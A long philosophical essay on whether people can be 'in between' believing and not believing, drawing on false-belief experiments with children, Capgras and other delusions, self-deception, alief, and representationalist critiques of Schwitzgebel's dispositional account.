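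This works for the shop but not for Roshini, who learns nothing between listing the primes and defining them. She knows the whole time that 1 is not a prime, but sometimes it doesn't come to mind. To make the formula fit, Rowbottom would have to count as her information only what she is thinking of at the time.

Rowbottom's fallback is that an in-between state might just be a credence that is "highly sensitive to changes in context". On this view, Juliet's confidence in racial equality is high when she is debating and low when she is looking at her students. Schwitzgebel replies by asking what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither the debates nor her students. This reply isn't strong, because Rowbottom could say that her general attitude consists of all the credences she would have in different situations. He would then be describing her much as Schwitzgebel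 recommends, by listing how she would respond in each circumstance.

A better reply is that Juliet can respond in both ways at once. When she grades a black student's essay that argues for racial equality, she might agree with its conclusion but underrate the essay because of who wrote it. The context doesn't change, so a credence that varies with context can't explain the conflict.

Rowbottom could still insist that only one of these responses reflects what she believes. He distrusts feelings as a guide to belief, and quotes Frank Ramsey's remark that "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". Ramsey preferred to judge what people believe by how they bet. One experiment with small children has come close to testing what betting leaves out.

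### Children who look one way and answer another

In *Gradual Belief Change in Children* (1999), Schwitzgebel argues that major changes in a child's thinking are unlikely to happen instantly, so children must often pass through a period between failing to understand something and understanding it. He thought psychologists had largely overlooked this period in two areas. One was object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. The other was false belief, the understanding that people can be mistaken and will act on their mistaken beliefs.

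In a typical false-belief task, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone moves it while she is away. The experimenter asks where she will look for it when she comes back. According to the developmental psychologist Hannes Rakoczy, children typically answer correctly from about the age of four. Younger children usually name the place where the object really is.

In 1994, Wendy Clements and Josef Perner also recorded where children looked while they waited for the character to return. The children were 29 to 54 months old, according to a summary by Scott and colleagues (2012). Of those aged 35 months and over, 88 per cent looked at the original location, where the character would wrongly expect to find the object. Of the younger children, 77 per cent looked where it really was. So children began to look where the character would search around their third birthday, about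 a year before most children can say the right answer.

The exact age seems to depend on the procedure. In a later experiment with a slightly different method, 71 per cent of children aged 43 to 47 months looked mainly at the original location, but only 26 per cent of those aged 34 to 42 months did.

Ruffman and colleagues (2001), in *Does eye gaze indicate implicit knowledge of false belief?*, had children aged three to five bet counters on where a character would go. The children bet very highly on the answer they gave, even when their eyes had gone to the other place. Other conditions showed that their bets were sensitive to even small amounts of doubt, so children who were torn between two answers should have bet modestly. This is evidence against the credence-based explanation that a three-year-old who looks one way and answers the other is just unsure.

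If bets measure belief, these children were confident of the wrong answer, and their credences don't explain why they looked at the right place. Rowbottom could reply that looking somewhere isn't a sign of belief. That would keep his account simple, but only by excluding some of the child's responses, and he and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether those responses count. Ruffman and colleagues concluded that children also go through periods when they can give the right answer but are not very sure of it, and a credence describes those periods well. Schwitzgebel can accept this, since he lists low confidence as one way people depart from a stereotype.

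It is less clear what the looking shows. A child might be following a simple rule that people who didn't see something don't know about it, without understanding that the character has a false belief. Many of the infant studies, most of which measured how long babies looked, have also failed to replicate, as Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) report. Perner himself helped recheck the influential findings on where 25-month-olds and adults look (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018), and other groups have reported failures to replicate such findings in toddlers, older children and even adults.

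*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a large collaboration between laboratories, reports a simpler test of whether people look in different places depending on whether a character knows something. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not do so in the way the researchers had predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated actions from a character's goals. These toddlers were younger than the children who looked correctly in 1994, so the result doesn't undermine the evidence for the mismatch in three-year-olds. It is, however, a reason not to assume that two-year-olds already have the part of the pattern that involves looking.

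There is some evidence against gradual change as well. Rakoczy points out that children start to pass many superficially different tasks at about the same time, and that their results on these tasks are correlated. This suggests that they acquire one new understanding rather than several separate habits. But a single understanding can still develop gradually. Group averages can't show how it develops in any one child, so some researchers tested 52 children repeatedly between the ages of three and five. According to Science News' account of the study, *Learning curve not so smooth*, nine children passed from the start. Of the 43 who failed at least one of their first three trials, only five had a rapid insight and then passed consistently, though some of the other 38 may have made no progress during the study.

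Moll and colleagues contrast researchers who think infants understand belief with researchers who think this understanding develops at four or five and who apply much stricter standards of evidence. On Schwitzgebel's view, the two groups could agree about everything a three-year-old would do and still disagree about whether the child understands belief, because one group gives more weight to where the child looks and the other to what the child says.

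### Choosing what to call belief

Schwitzgebel defends his account as useful, without claiming that the facts force it on us. In the 2002 paper, he says that asking which account of belief is the true one makes no more sense than asking whether an ace is really the highest card, regardless of the game. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), he argues that we should choose the account that serves us best. He calls a case "antecedently open" if we could reasonably classify it in more than one way, and he thinks our choice in such a case expresses what we care about.

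Schwitzgebel's main example is Daniel, a left-leaning graduate student who says, with complete confidence, that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as lawyers and professors. He tips generously and argues with his right-wing uncle. But he spontaneously defers to doctors and managers but not to waiters, and when he tries to be nice to a man clearing tables, he sounds condescending. Daniel suspects this about himself. *Intellectualists* hold that his sincere endorsement of the claim is enough, or nearly enough, for him to believe it. Schwitzgebel holds that to believe it fully, Daniel would also have to live that way.

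Schwitzgebel argues that "belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, so we should use it for the most important thing it could plausibly stand for. He thinks that thing is how people act and react in general, and he would use "judgment" for what they endorse on reflection. He says intellectualism encourages "noxiously comfortable" opinions of ourselves, because it would let Daniel find out whether he believes in equal respect just by asking himself whether he agrees with it. On Schwitzgebel's account, Daniel would also have to look at how he treats people.

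Schwitzgebel admits that his account has a drawback. We talk about beliefs partly to report what people would say and partly to predict what they will do, and in Daniel's case the two don't match. If someone asks Daniel whether he believes that the working poor deserve equal respect, the natural answer is "yes", and a speech about his reactions to waiters would miss the point. Daniel might also take it badly if we denied that he believed it. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be easier for him to hear that he is in between believing it and not believing it, especially since most of us are like him about something.

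The argument gives a reason to use the word "belief" in a certain way, and its strength depends on the aims behind it. Someone who mainly wants to know which side Daniel will take in an argument has little reason to adopt Schwitzgebel's usage. Even a philosopher who shares his aims could follow Gendler, keep "belief" for what people endorse, and draw attention to the rest under another name. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to that in principle, but he guesses that philosophers would be slower to change their habits that way.

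## Delusion and self-deception: beliefs, other states, or something between

Bridget's son is dealing drugs from his bedroom, but she insists that he has constant visitors because his social life is busy. Yet she becomes uncomfortable whenever anyone mentions drugs, and much of her behaviour suggests that she believes he is dealing. Sharon has the Capgras delusion and says that impostors have replaced her parents. She clearly cares about her parents, but she doesn't seem very worried about what has happened to them, and she still recognises the supposed impostors as her parents when they talk on the phone. Sonali says that a glass-bottomed bridge over the Grand Canyon is perfectly safe, but when asked to cross it, she sweats and can't step onto it. Max rejects racism and sexism, but tests of his automatic responses show that he tends to treat people differently depending on whether they are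 men or women, and black or white.

In *Belief and Its Bedfellows* (2013), Tim Bayne and Anandi Hattiangadi describe these four people as cases in which we find it hard to know what to say. Philosophers on both sides of the debate about in-between answers cite the chapter. Bayne has since cited it for the idea that some states are importantly like beliefs without fully being beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) lists it among the challenges to Schwitzgebel, on the ground that delusions play the role of beliefs in explaining and predicting what people do. These descriptions don't strictly conflict, because a state might play much of that role without fully being a belief.

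Max is much like Juliet, the professor whose reactions to her students don't match her principles. Sonali is much like the man trembling on the glass floor. Schwitzgebel thinks that man fully believes the floor will hold him. Sharon and Bridget are harder to classify.

### The Capgras delusion

Psychiatrists usually treat delusions as beliefs. The standard American diagnostic manual defines a delusion as a false belief that someone holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary. Philosophers call the view that delusions are beliefs *doxasticism*. Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014) report in *The Causal Role Argument* that this view is not very popular among philosophers.

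How people develop the Capgras delusion gives doxasticism some support. Most people's bodies respond more strongly to a familiar face than to an unfamiliar one, but in people with Capgras this difference is missing. Sharon may see a face that looks exactly like her mother's but feels wrong, and conclude that the woman is an impostor. That can't be the whole explanation, because some people with damage to the front of the brain also lack the normal response and never form the delusion. Many researchers therefore add a second factor, such as biased reasoning or a failure to drop the idea despite evidence against it. Even on this account, Sharon is trying to make sense of her experience, which is an ordinary way to form a belief.

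The case against doxasticism is that delusions often don't respond to evidence or guide action as beliefs should. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) describes a young woman who said she was dead. She agreed that dead people don't usually move or talk and that she did both, but she still said she was dead. Another patient claimed that the nurses wanted to poison him, but he ate the food they brought.

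Bortolotti and Miyazono reply that many ordinary beliefs have the same faults. People keep their prejudices and superstitions despite plenty of counter-evidence, and scientists cling to theories they have worked on for years. Hypocrites don't act on everything they profess. If these faults show that Sharon doesn't believe her parents are impostors, they may also show that superstitious people don't believe their superstitions. Noordhof, in *Delusion and Nondoxasticism*, adds that anyone who denies that delusions are beliefs must identify a state that someone can be in without thereby believing its content.

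The philosopher Marga Reimer compares delusions to penguins, which are odd birds but still birds. Bayne (2010), in *Delusions as Doxastic States*, points out that an opponent could compare them to whales, which look like fish but aren't. Neither comparison settles how odd a state can be and still count as a belief. Wilkinson (2014) describes this as the general problem of distinguishing doing something badly from not doing it at all.

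Gregory Currie thinks delusions are imaginings that people mistake for beliefs. On his view, Sharon imagines that impostors have replaced her parents and falsely believes that she believes it. This easily explains why she isn't searching for her parents, since people don't search for someone they only imagine is missing. According to The Brains Blog's *Imagination and delusion*, that is the main attraction of the view.

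Currie's view that delusions are imaginings is less plausible for patients who act on them. Some people with Capgras have assaulted or killed the supposed impostor, and one man who took his father for a robot decapitated him to look for the batteries. Currie allows that such an imagining can move someone to act as a belief would, but the more it functions like a belief, the less reason there is to call it imagining.

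Levy, in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, criticises a similar explanation of people who say that the Earth is flat or that senior politicians are abusing kidnapped children. He argues that some of these people are insincere, and that what the others believe explains much of their odd behaviour, so we needn't say that they only imagine it. Believing that the Earth is flat, for example, might make little difference to someone's daily life. This defence doesn't work as well for Capgras, because believing that someone has taken your mother would give you strong reasons to act.

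Andy Egan proposes that delusions are a mixture of belief and imagination, which he calls *bimaginations*. On his view, Sharon's state is like a belief because she sincerely asserts that her parents are impostors, and like an imagining because she doesn't go looking for her real parents. Egan thinks most of our mental states are not mixed in this way because a creature that combined the two roles would fare worse.

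Whether a state could fall between belief and imagination depends on how we define belief. If we define it by what it does, Bayne sees no difficulty, since there are many possible roles between those of belief and imagination. But then he sees little difference between calling Sharon's state a bimagination and calling it an unusual belief. He thinks our ordinary concept of belief may not settle which is right.

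Alternatively, we might define a belief by what it *ought* to do. Someone who believes that there are penguins is committed to there being penguins and is mistaken if there are none, whereas someone who daydreams that he is Napoleon has made no mistake. Bayne can't see how a state could fall halfway between believing and daydreaming, because either it ought to be true or there is no such requirement.

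This is a good objection to positing a new kind of attitude with its own standards, but it doesn't show that every patient must be either clearly committed or clearly not. Bayne thinks that some delusions involve such a commitment, that others may be a sort of imaginative charade, and that in some cases there may be no fact of the matter. His view leaves room for in-between cases, though not for bimaginations.

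### Half-mad belief

In *Mad Belief?*, Schwitzgebel (2011) argues for in-between cases by imagining Daiyu, a woman who supposedly believes that most pearls are white. She got this belief by watching the sun set over the Pacific for four seconds. She says that most pearls are black, and a translucent purple pearl wouldn't surprise her. The supposed belief instead makes her flush on the left side of her body when she talks on the telephone, and say "seventeen" whenever someone asks her for a number between one and twenty.

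It seems clear that Daiyu doesn't believe that most pearls are white. Schwitzgebel concludes that a state can't be a belief unless it functions as one in the person who has it. We can imagine a long series of people between Daiyu and an ordinary believer, each slightly more like a believer than the last. If there is no exact point where belief begins, some of these people must be in between believing and not believing.

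The argument shows that in-between cases are possible, but Schwitzgebel admits it doesn't show that delusions are among them. One could hold that if Sharon sincerely says her parents are impostors whenever the subject comes up, that is enough for her to count as believing it. He replies, as he later did about Daniel, that what someone sincerely says is not enough. He adapts Frank Ramsey's idea that beliefs are the maps by which we steer, and says many people with delusions have no single consistent map.

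Schwitzgebel's view sounds like Egan's, but they differ on whether Sharon's case calls for a new kind of state. Egan says that she is in a definite state for which we lacked a name. Schwitzgebel says that she, like Ellen, only partly fits the pattern for a belief.

A change of mind could explain Sharon's telephone calls without any in-between state, but not why she is so calm about her missing parents while she is looking at their supposed replacements. Reimer thinks that people with delusions may believe them only while attending to the evidence that prompted them, and Bayne finds this plausible for a real patient who, like Sharon, recognized his parents on the telephone. On this view, Sharon fully believes that her parents are impostors when she sees them, but not when she hears them.

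### How often people act on their delusions

Sharon's calm is common in Capgras but not typical of all delusions. *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* (Tumulty 2011) cites several clinical studies. In one, 96 of 100 people with delusions of persecution said they had done something in the past month to protect themselves, such as avoiding a place they thought dangerous.

Studies of people with a wider range of delusions found that fewer of them acted on their delusions. In one, people who knew the patients said 77 per cent of them had definitely or probably acted on some delusion in the past month, but only about half had acted on their main one. Of 79 patients who reported on themselves, 40 per cent said they had not acted on their main delusion. These figures are rough because what patients remembered doing often didn't match what others had seen. Observers may also wrongly attribute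 a patient's action to a delusion.

Two studies found that about 30 per cent of patients with Capgras delusion had friendly feelings towards the supposed impostor. One man said he was grateful to his absent wife for arranging such a nice substitute. A review found violence in 18 per cent of 260 cases of Capgras and related delusions, but didn't record whether the delusions had caused the violence.

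In one study, an interviewer told 79 patients about something that seemed to contradict their delusion. Fifty-four ignored it, and 20 changed how convinced they were, at least during the interview. Only one explained it away in keeping with the delusion. Tumulty thinks a believer would respond as that one patient did, and takes the rarity of this response as a sign that many of these patients lacked some of the dispositions that go with belief. But people also ignore evidence against things they plainly believe, so ignoring it is weaker evidence that a patient lacks those dispositions than failing to look for a missing wife.

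Patients in this study were more likely to act on a delusion if they were *less* convinced of it. The researchers suggest that some may have acted to check whether it was true. If so, we can't simply treat acting on a delusion as a measure of how firmly someone believes it.

These results make it unlikely that one answer fits all delusions. A man who changes his route every day to avoid the people he says are persecuting him does much of what a believer would do. Someone who chats happily with the woman he says has replaced his wife does much less of it, so his case is a better candidate for an in-between answer.

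### Bortolotti's reply

Lisa Bortolotti defended doxasticism in her book *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs*, where she briefly considered and rejected a "sliding scale" between belief and its absence. She thought such a scale would make it hard to say whether someone with a delusion had acted intentionally, and so would complicate questions of ethics and policy. Schwitzgebel answers that in many cases these questions *are* complicated, and that a theory that makes them look easy is misleading. He adds that Bortolotti comes close to his view near the end of the book, where she says that patients usually endorse their delusions only in part.

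Bortolotti's *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (2011) replies to Schwitzgebel, who by her description holds that delusions are "failed attempts at believing or not-quite-beliefs". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she objects that delusions, like beliefs, help explain and predict intentional action. For example, some people who think they are dead stop eating and washing. One man who thought he had a second head, belonging to his wife's gynaecologist, was hospitalised after trying to shoot it off. It is hard to explain why he did this without mentioning his delusion.

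This is a strong reply to anyone who says that delusions are empty words, but a weaker one to Schwitzgebel, who expects people between believing and not believing to do some of the things a believer would do. If we say that Sharon believes her parents are impostors, we can predict what she will say when they walk in, but we will be wrong to predict that she will search for her real parents.

Bortolotti and Miyazono offer another explanation for such failures. Many mental illnesses, especially schizophrenia, weaken motivation, so a patient may have a belief and even intend to act on it but never do so. They also worry that reserving the word "belief" for states that respond to evidence and guide action would leave us with far fewer beliefs. *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs* partly accepts this consequence and proposes treating many delusions, and many of the ordinary irrational states to which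 Bortolotti compares them, as in between. This is consistent, and we lose less than it may seem, because people can be in between to different degrees and it will often still be convenient to say that they believe something.

### Can Schwitzgebel's account show that delusions are beliefs?

Before Schwitzgebel wrote about delusions, Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie used his account of belief to argue that delusions are beliefs. They argued that patients, like stingy Joe, can have an excuse for not doing what we expect of a believer. For example, a man with the delusion that his wife has been kidnapped may not call the police because he fears that they will send him to a psychiatric hospital.

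Tumulty objects that Bayne and Pacherie don't distinguish excuses from signs that the disposition is missing. Fear of hospital looks like an excuse, but someone who really thought his wife was in danger would probably risk a short stay there to save her, unless he also thought it would stop him from looking for her himself.

Weak motivation is a better excuse, since the patient's belief might be intact and lead him to act as soon as his motivation returned. However, research on schizophrenia suggests that people sometimes lack motivation because they have trouble keeping in mind what they would gain by acting. A patient may fail to look for his wife because he doesn't steadily think of her as missing, or doesn't conclude that she is in danger. His lack of motivation then doesn't excuse his inaction, because it results from his not fully believing that she is gone.

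Tumulty has a more general objection. If there is no further fact about what Ellen "really" believes, there is none about this patient either, and Schwitzgebel's account lets us choose whichever description will mislead our listeners least. In some conversations, the least misleading description might be that he imagines his wife is an impostor. So Bayne and Pacherie can't use the account to show that Currie is wrong.

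They might point out that people do say things like "he believes he is dead". Tumulty answers that people may say this because they know the man is ill and don't expect him to behave like an ordinary believer. Switching to another theory may not help either. Noordhof argues in *Doxasticism and Delusion* that representationalist accounts of belief also fail to settle the dispute.

### What Bridget believes

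On Donald Davidson's account of self-deception, Bridget has two contradictory beliefs. She believes that her son is dealing drugs, and because this upsets her, she acts in ways that cause her to believe he isn't. If she does this on purpose, it is puzzling how she can trick herself while knowing the truth. Davidson answers that she can keep herself unaware of one of the beliefs.

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that real people can hold two contradictory beliefs at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he cites a woman who could not move her left arm after a stroke and needed a wheelchair, but claimed she could walk and clap. People who deny their disability in this way often avoid tasks that require movement when failure would have serious consequences, and may admit to "arthritis", which suggests that they have some idea of what is wrong. Others reply that brain damage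 may keep them from discovering the disability. Levy says only that they have a belief *or strong suspicion*, which they may not have fully formed, so it is less clear that they hold two contradictory beliefs.

On Alfred Mele's view, people deceive themselves when what they want affects how they treat the evidence. Bridget wants her son to be innocent, so she might notice how popular he is and pay little attention to how briefly his friends stay. She can end up with one false belief, without also believing the truth or trying to deceive herself. If so, her discomfort needs another explanation, such as a lingering doubt.

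Whether Bridget deceives herself intentionally may not have a simple answer. Suppose she changes the subject whenever someone mentions drugs. She does that on purpose, and it helps protect her opinion of her son, but she may only want to avoid an unpleasant conversation. If she has some idea of what the conversation would reveal and avoids it partly for that reason, it is hard to say whether she intends to keep herself from knowing.

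Tamar Gendler proposes that a self-deceived person is often *pretending*. On this view, Bridget believes that her son is dealing but pretends that he isn't. The pretence does most of what a belief normally does, since it feels true to her and she acts on it in many situations.

Doggett's *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler* tests Gendler's description with two examples. Alan writes terrible philosophy and badgers Oxford University Press to publish his collected papers, although he judges other people's work well and knows what the press expects. Bob is six and spends all day pretending to be a troll, talking like one and thinking about eating rotting flesh. Both seem to fit Gendler's description, but only Alan is irrational.

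Gendler can reply that Alan, unlike Bob, has lost track of what he believes. If someone asked Bob in earnest, he would know that he is a boy. This reply improves her account but makes it depend heavily on Alan's mistake about his own mind, as Currie's account of delusions does. And if Alan's pretence feels true to him and guides nearly everything he does, it is not obvious why we should call it a pretence.

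Schwitzgebel calls his version of Bridget Geraldine. She secretly sniffs her son's clothes for marijuana, yet feels smug when a neighbour in tears describes her own child's drug problem. Geraldine may tell her husband one thing and her son another. Schwitzgebel would describe these responses without insisting that she believes either that her son smokes or that he doesn't.

This avoids crediting Geraldine with two contradictory beliefs, but it doesn't explain what makes her self-deceived. Ellen's dispositions about Spanish nouns are also mixed, and she isn't deceiving herself. To explain how Geraldine got into this condition, we need something like Mele's account of how self-deception comes about, which fits well with Schwitzgebel's account of the state it can leave someone in.

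### Alief, and whether we need it

Gendler's later idea of *alief*, which covers automatic responses such as Juliet's surprise, might also explain self-deception. An alief consists of a representation of something, a feeling about it, and a readiness to act, which typically occur together. Sonali's alief on the bridge might be roughly "long drop, frightening, get back". Sonali can have this alief while believing that the bridge is safe, so Gendler doesn't have to say that Sonali has contradictory beliefs or is unsure.

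As one example, Gendler describes borrowing cash from a friend after leaving her wallet at home in another state. She knew where the wallet was, but still reached into her bag for it to put the money away. In an experiment from 1990, people put sugar into two containers and labelled one "sucrose" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to eat from the second, although they knew it contained sugar. Gendler thinks they had an alief about cyanide.

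Doggett wonders whether alief is one state. Everyone can agree that Gendler noticed the cash, felt that she should keep it safe, and started to put it away, but it is unclear what we add by calling these three things a single state. Doggett compares this with David Lewis's "trout-turkey", an object made of part of a trout and part of a turkey, which we could name without learning anything new about fish or birds. Gendler replies that we may need three terms to describe an alief only because our vocabulary is limited. She also suggests that beliefs and desires may develop out of more basic associations of this kind.

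Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, calls alief a controversial new category and notes that other philosophers try to explain the same cases with belief alone. One could make a similar complaint about bimagination, because if we introduce a new state whenever someone's behaviour doesn't match a familiar one, we may end up with nearly as many states as puzzling cases.

Tumulty, in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, identifies an assumption that encourages this: whenever we fail at one mental activity, we must be succeeding at another. Someone who tries to waltz and fails badly isn't thereby performing some other dance. Similarly, Sharon could fall short of believing that her parents are impostors without successfully imagining or bimagining it.

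A new category is still worth having if it leads us to expect something we wouldn't have expected otherwise. Alief does better on this test than bimagination. If Sonali's fear is an alief, walking across the bridge every day should calm her more than reading its safety record. Gendler could be wrong about this, but we could test it. Calling Sharon's state a bimagination mainly restates what we already noticed about her, and gives us no obvious way to predict whether she will look for her parents tomorrow.

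## The case for a yes-or-no answer: beliefs as stored representations

Ben read an email saying the bridge was closed, but drove to it anyway on his way to work. Schwitzgebel says Ben is in between believing and not believing that it is closed. A simpler explanation is that Ben stored the fact when he read the email and failed to retrieve it while driving. If so, the fact was in his memory the whole time, and there is a definite answer to whether he believed it, even if nobody watching him could tell.

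Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, offer explanations of this kind for several of Schwitzgebel's best-known cases. They are representationalists who think beliefs are structured rather like sentences. They also argue that psychologists have learned a good deal about how beliefs form and change that dispositionalists can't explain.

### What the "belief box" commits one to

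Schwitzgebel describes the strong form of representationalism in a blog post, *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). On this view, when someone believes something, their mind normally contains a representation with exactly that content. Apart from brief or rare exceptions, the representation is either there or not. People act as they do because specific representations interact. So Juliet's "belief box" should either contain the sentence "all races are equally intelligent" or lack it.

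Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that philosophers talk of a belief box and a desire box to mark how a representation is used, not where it is stored. Sydney has the same representation whether she believes that there is beer in the fridge or merely wants there to be, but she uses it differently. This leaves open how the mind stores beliefs, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the mind keeps them in separate *fragments*, which can contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis wasn't a representationalist, and one can accept fragments without being one. But separate storage would explain how contradictory beliefs survive, because the person rarely retrieves them together.

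On this account, Juliet has both beliefs. She uses the egalitarian one when she argues and plans, while the other drives her quick reactions to students. Geraldine likewise believes both that her son smokes marijuana and that he doesn't, even when she is at work and thinking about neither.

The man with the fading name has only one belief, which gets harder to reach. He may need more effort to retrieve the name, or a stronger hint. His access to the belief changes gradually, but that doesn't have to mean he has the belief only to some degree.

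Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also think that Schwitzgebel's cases are of different kinds. They agree about the fading name, and they think Antonio has conflicting beliefs about God. But they suspect that Juliet and Ben each have a conscious belief that conflicts with a state inaccessible to consciousness. They compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they can't see an object but still steer around it.

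Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum therefore count the source of Juliet's bias as a belief, while Moore and Botterill doubt that it is the same kind of state as her conscious beliefs. Both sides could be right about what is in her head. To settle whether she believes that black students are less intelligent, we would also have to decide what a stored state must do to be a belief, which was part of the original dispute.

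### Do the experiments support stored beliefs?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely heavily on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend a long time turning knobs for no purpose, then asked them to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Some were paid $1 for this lie and others $20. Afterwards, the people paid $1 said they had liked the task more than the people paid $20 did.

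The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie and $1 wasn't. Someone who had lied for almost nothing had to doubt their own decency or decide that the task had been fun after all. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs are particular things in the mind that act on one another according to psychological laws. They say a dispositionalist can report that these people's dispositions changed but can't explain why.

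Researchers later replaced the payments with a choice. They asked people to argue for something they opposed, and reminded only some of them that they could refuse. The researchers expected those who felt free to refuse to change their minds more, because they couldn't blame the experimenter. A 1983 experiment with only ten people in each group found a very large effect.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Students wrote either in favour of an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees, or about something else. Being free to refuse to argue for the policy made no difference to how students rated it. Average support was 2.60 among those who could refuse and 2.66 among those who were simply instructed to write. It was 2.14 among students who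 wrote about something else, so arguing for the policy did make people slightly more favourable to it.

The students who argued against their own view also felt more conflicted, at about 2.6 on a five-point scale compared with 1.9 for the others. But among those who were free to refuse, the most conflicted students supported the policy less afterwards. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort, although these students may have opposed the policy most strongly to begin with. Some students may also have persuaded themselves with the arguments they thought of. Vaidis and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with $1 and $20, so they haven't refuted its result, but they have cast doubt on the usual explanation for it.

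In another kind of dissonance experiment, someone ranks twelve records and then chooses one of the middle two to take home. When he ranks them again, he puts the one he chose higher than before and the other lower. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, this happens only to people who have forgotten their first ranking, and the effect is larger in people with amnesia who can't form explicit new memories. That would suggest that people adjust their opinions without realising it. But his choice is also evidence of which record he liked better all along, and his second ranking might just be more accurate than his first. A careful experimenter therefore has to compare him with people who rank the records twice before choosing.

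Other findings support stored representations better, though we learn less from them about belief in particular. People recognise "nurse" as a word more quickly after reading "doctor", which is one of the most reliable effects in cognitive science. People also sort cards faster and with fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions pick out the same cards, so how people represent the task seems to affect how well they do it.

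In a third experiment, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When the researchers then flashed a 3 too briefly to be noticed, people responded faster to an 8. Flashing an 8 didn't speed up their response to a 3. A mere association between the two numbers should have worked in both directions, so people seem to have drawn an inference from the structure of the sentence.

A dispositionalist can agree that representations explain these results and still deny that believing something consists in storing one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that if representations explain the results, then beliefs are those representations. But they accept that we can explain why someone has no credit card debt by saying that she is conscientious, without supposing that conscientiousness is a particular thing inside her that causes her behavior. The experiments show that we need representations to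 explain how people think, but they don't settle whether belief is more like a personality trait or a stored memory, and much of the dispute depends on that.

### Socrates and the hemlock

Moore and Botterill think belief is quite unlike a personality trait, because what people do with a belief depends on everything else they think and want. Socrates believed that his cup contained hemlock, and he drank it. Someone who believes it is 6.30 in the morning may get up to catch a train or go back to sleep. Even the belief that there is beer in the fridge has a stereotype only because so many people like beer, and a strict teetotaller who believed it might throw the beer out.

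Many beliefs, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, have little connection with what most people do. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are stored information, and that a belief has no particular effect until it combines with other states of mind. The information does not have to be in sentences, because people also know what coffee smells like and how to find their way around a city.

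Schwitzgebel has a partial answer, because his stereotypes include inferences and feelings as well as actions. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would infer that he died on an island, and would be surprised to read that he died in Paris. Other desires can also excuse a failure to fit the stereotype, as they did for stingy Joe. But the list of what a believer would do soon becomes endless, and the easiest way to work out what belongs on it is to ask what follows from the belief's content together with the person's other beliefs and desires. Representationalists can explain why this works by saying that the person has stored that content and reasons from it, while Schwitzgebel describes the pattern without explaining why its parts go together.

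### Two men who forgot a name

Suppose two old men knew a man named Konstantin at college. Neither can now recall his name, but both can usually pick it out of a list. The first man still has the name stored in memory but has trouble retrieving it. The second has lost the name and remembers only that it was long and began with K.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that the first man still believes that his friend was called Konstantin and the second doesn't. They recommend testing when a person can recall or recognise a name to find out what has gone wrong. If we remind the first man of a party where everyone was shouting his friend's name, the name may come back to him, and he will then be able to say it, spell it and correct anyone who gets it wrong. The same reminder won't help the second man, and he will have to guess if every name on the list is long and begins with K.

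Schwitzgebel can accept all of this. The two men would respond differently to the reminder and to the new list, so they have different dispositions, and he can say the first man is closer to believing. The two accounts differ in what they lead us to expect. If all of a man's abilities depend on one stored item, they should tend to return or vanish together. A dispositionalist has no reason to expect either this or the opposite.

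People might instead forget names in pieces, keeping the first letter after losing the rest. The representation would then be partial, and a representationalist would have to say how much must survive for someone to still have the belief. The representation might also be unstable, or available to only some mental processes.

Moore and Botterill accept that a representation might guide someone every day or once in a lifetime, and might affect all of their thinking or only one small part of it. They don't think representationalists need a rule for when someone with such a representation "really" believes, and they say that having a belief is "not always a simple yes-or-no matter". This is sensible, but it largely concedes the point about in-between cases. It is still definite which representations someone has and what those representations do. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give firmer answers.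 They admit that these will often conflict with our ordinary judgments about who believes what, but they would rather trust the science than those judgments.

### Does the hidden fact matter?

Schwitzgebel asks whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think we could find out. If she has stored only the first fact, she must infer the second, so she should usually take longer to confirm it. They admit that timing alone isn't decisive, because remembering an old password can take longer than working out that there are more atoms in the universe than there have been Presidents Bush.

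Schwitzgebel doubts that such tests could work. In his example, Sydney seems to believe that there is beer in the fridge, that there are at least three bottles, that they are cheap, that they are in the door, and so on. He calculates that if such beliefs can vary in nine ways, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion of them, too many for her to have stored them all. Counting whatever she could quickly work out from what she has stored as a belief would include too much. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 would already believe that 112 isn't divisible by 3, before adding the digits.

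*Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023) adds that it is hard to say which of these representations causes any particular action. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can reply that Sydney literally believes only what she has stored. But then she might believe that there is lager in the fridge door and not that there is beer in the fridge, although she would say, do and feel everything we expect of someone who believes both. That difference seems unlikely to matter to anyone asking what she believes.

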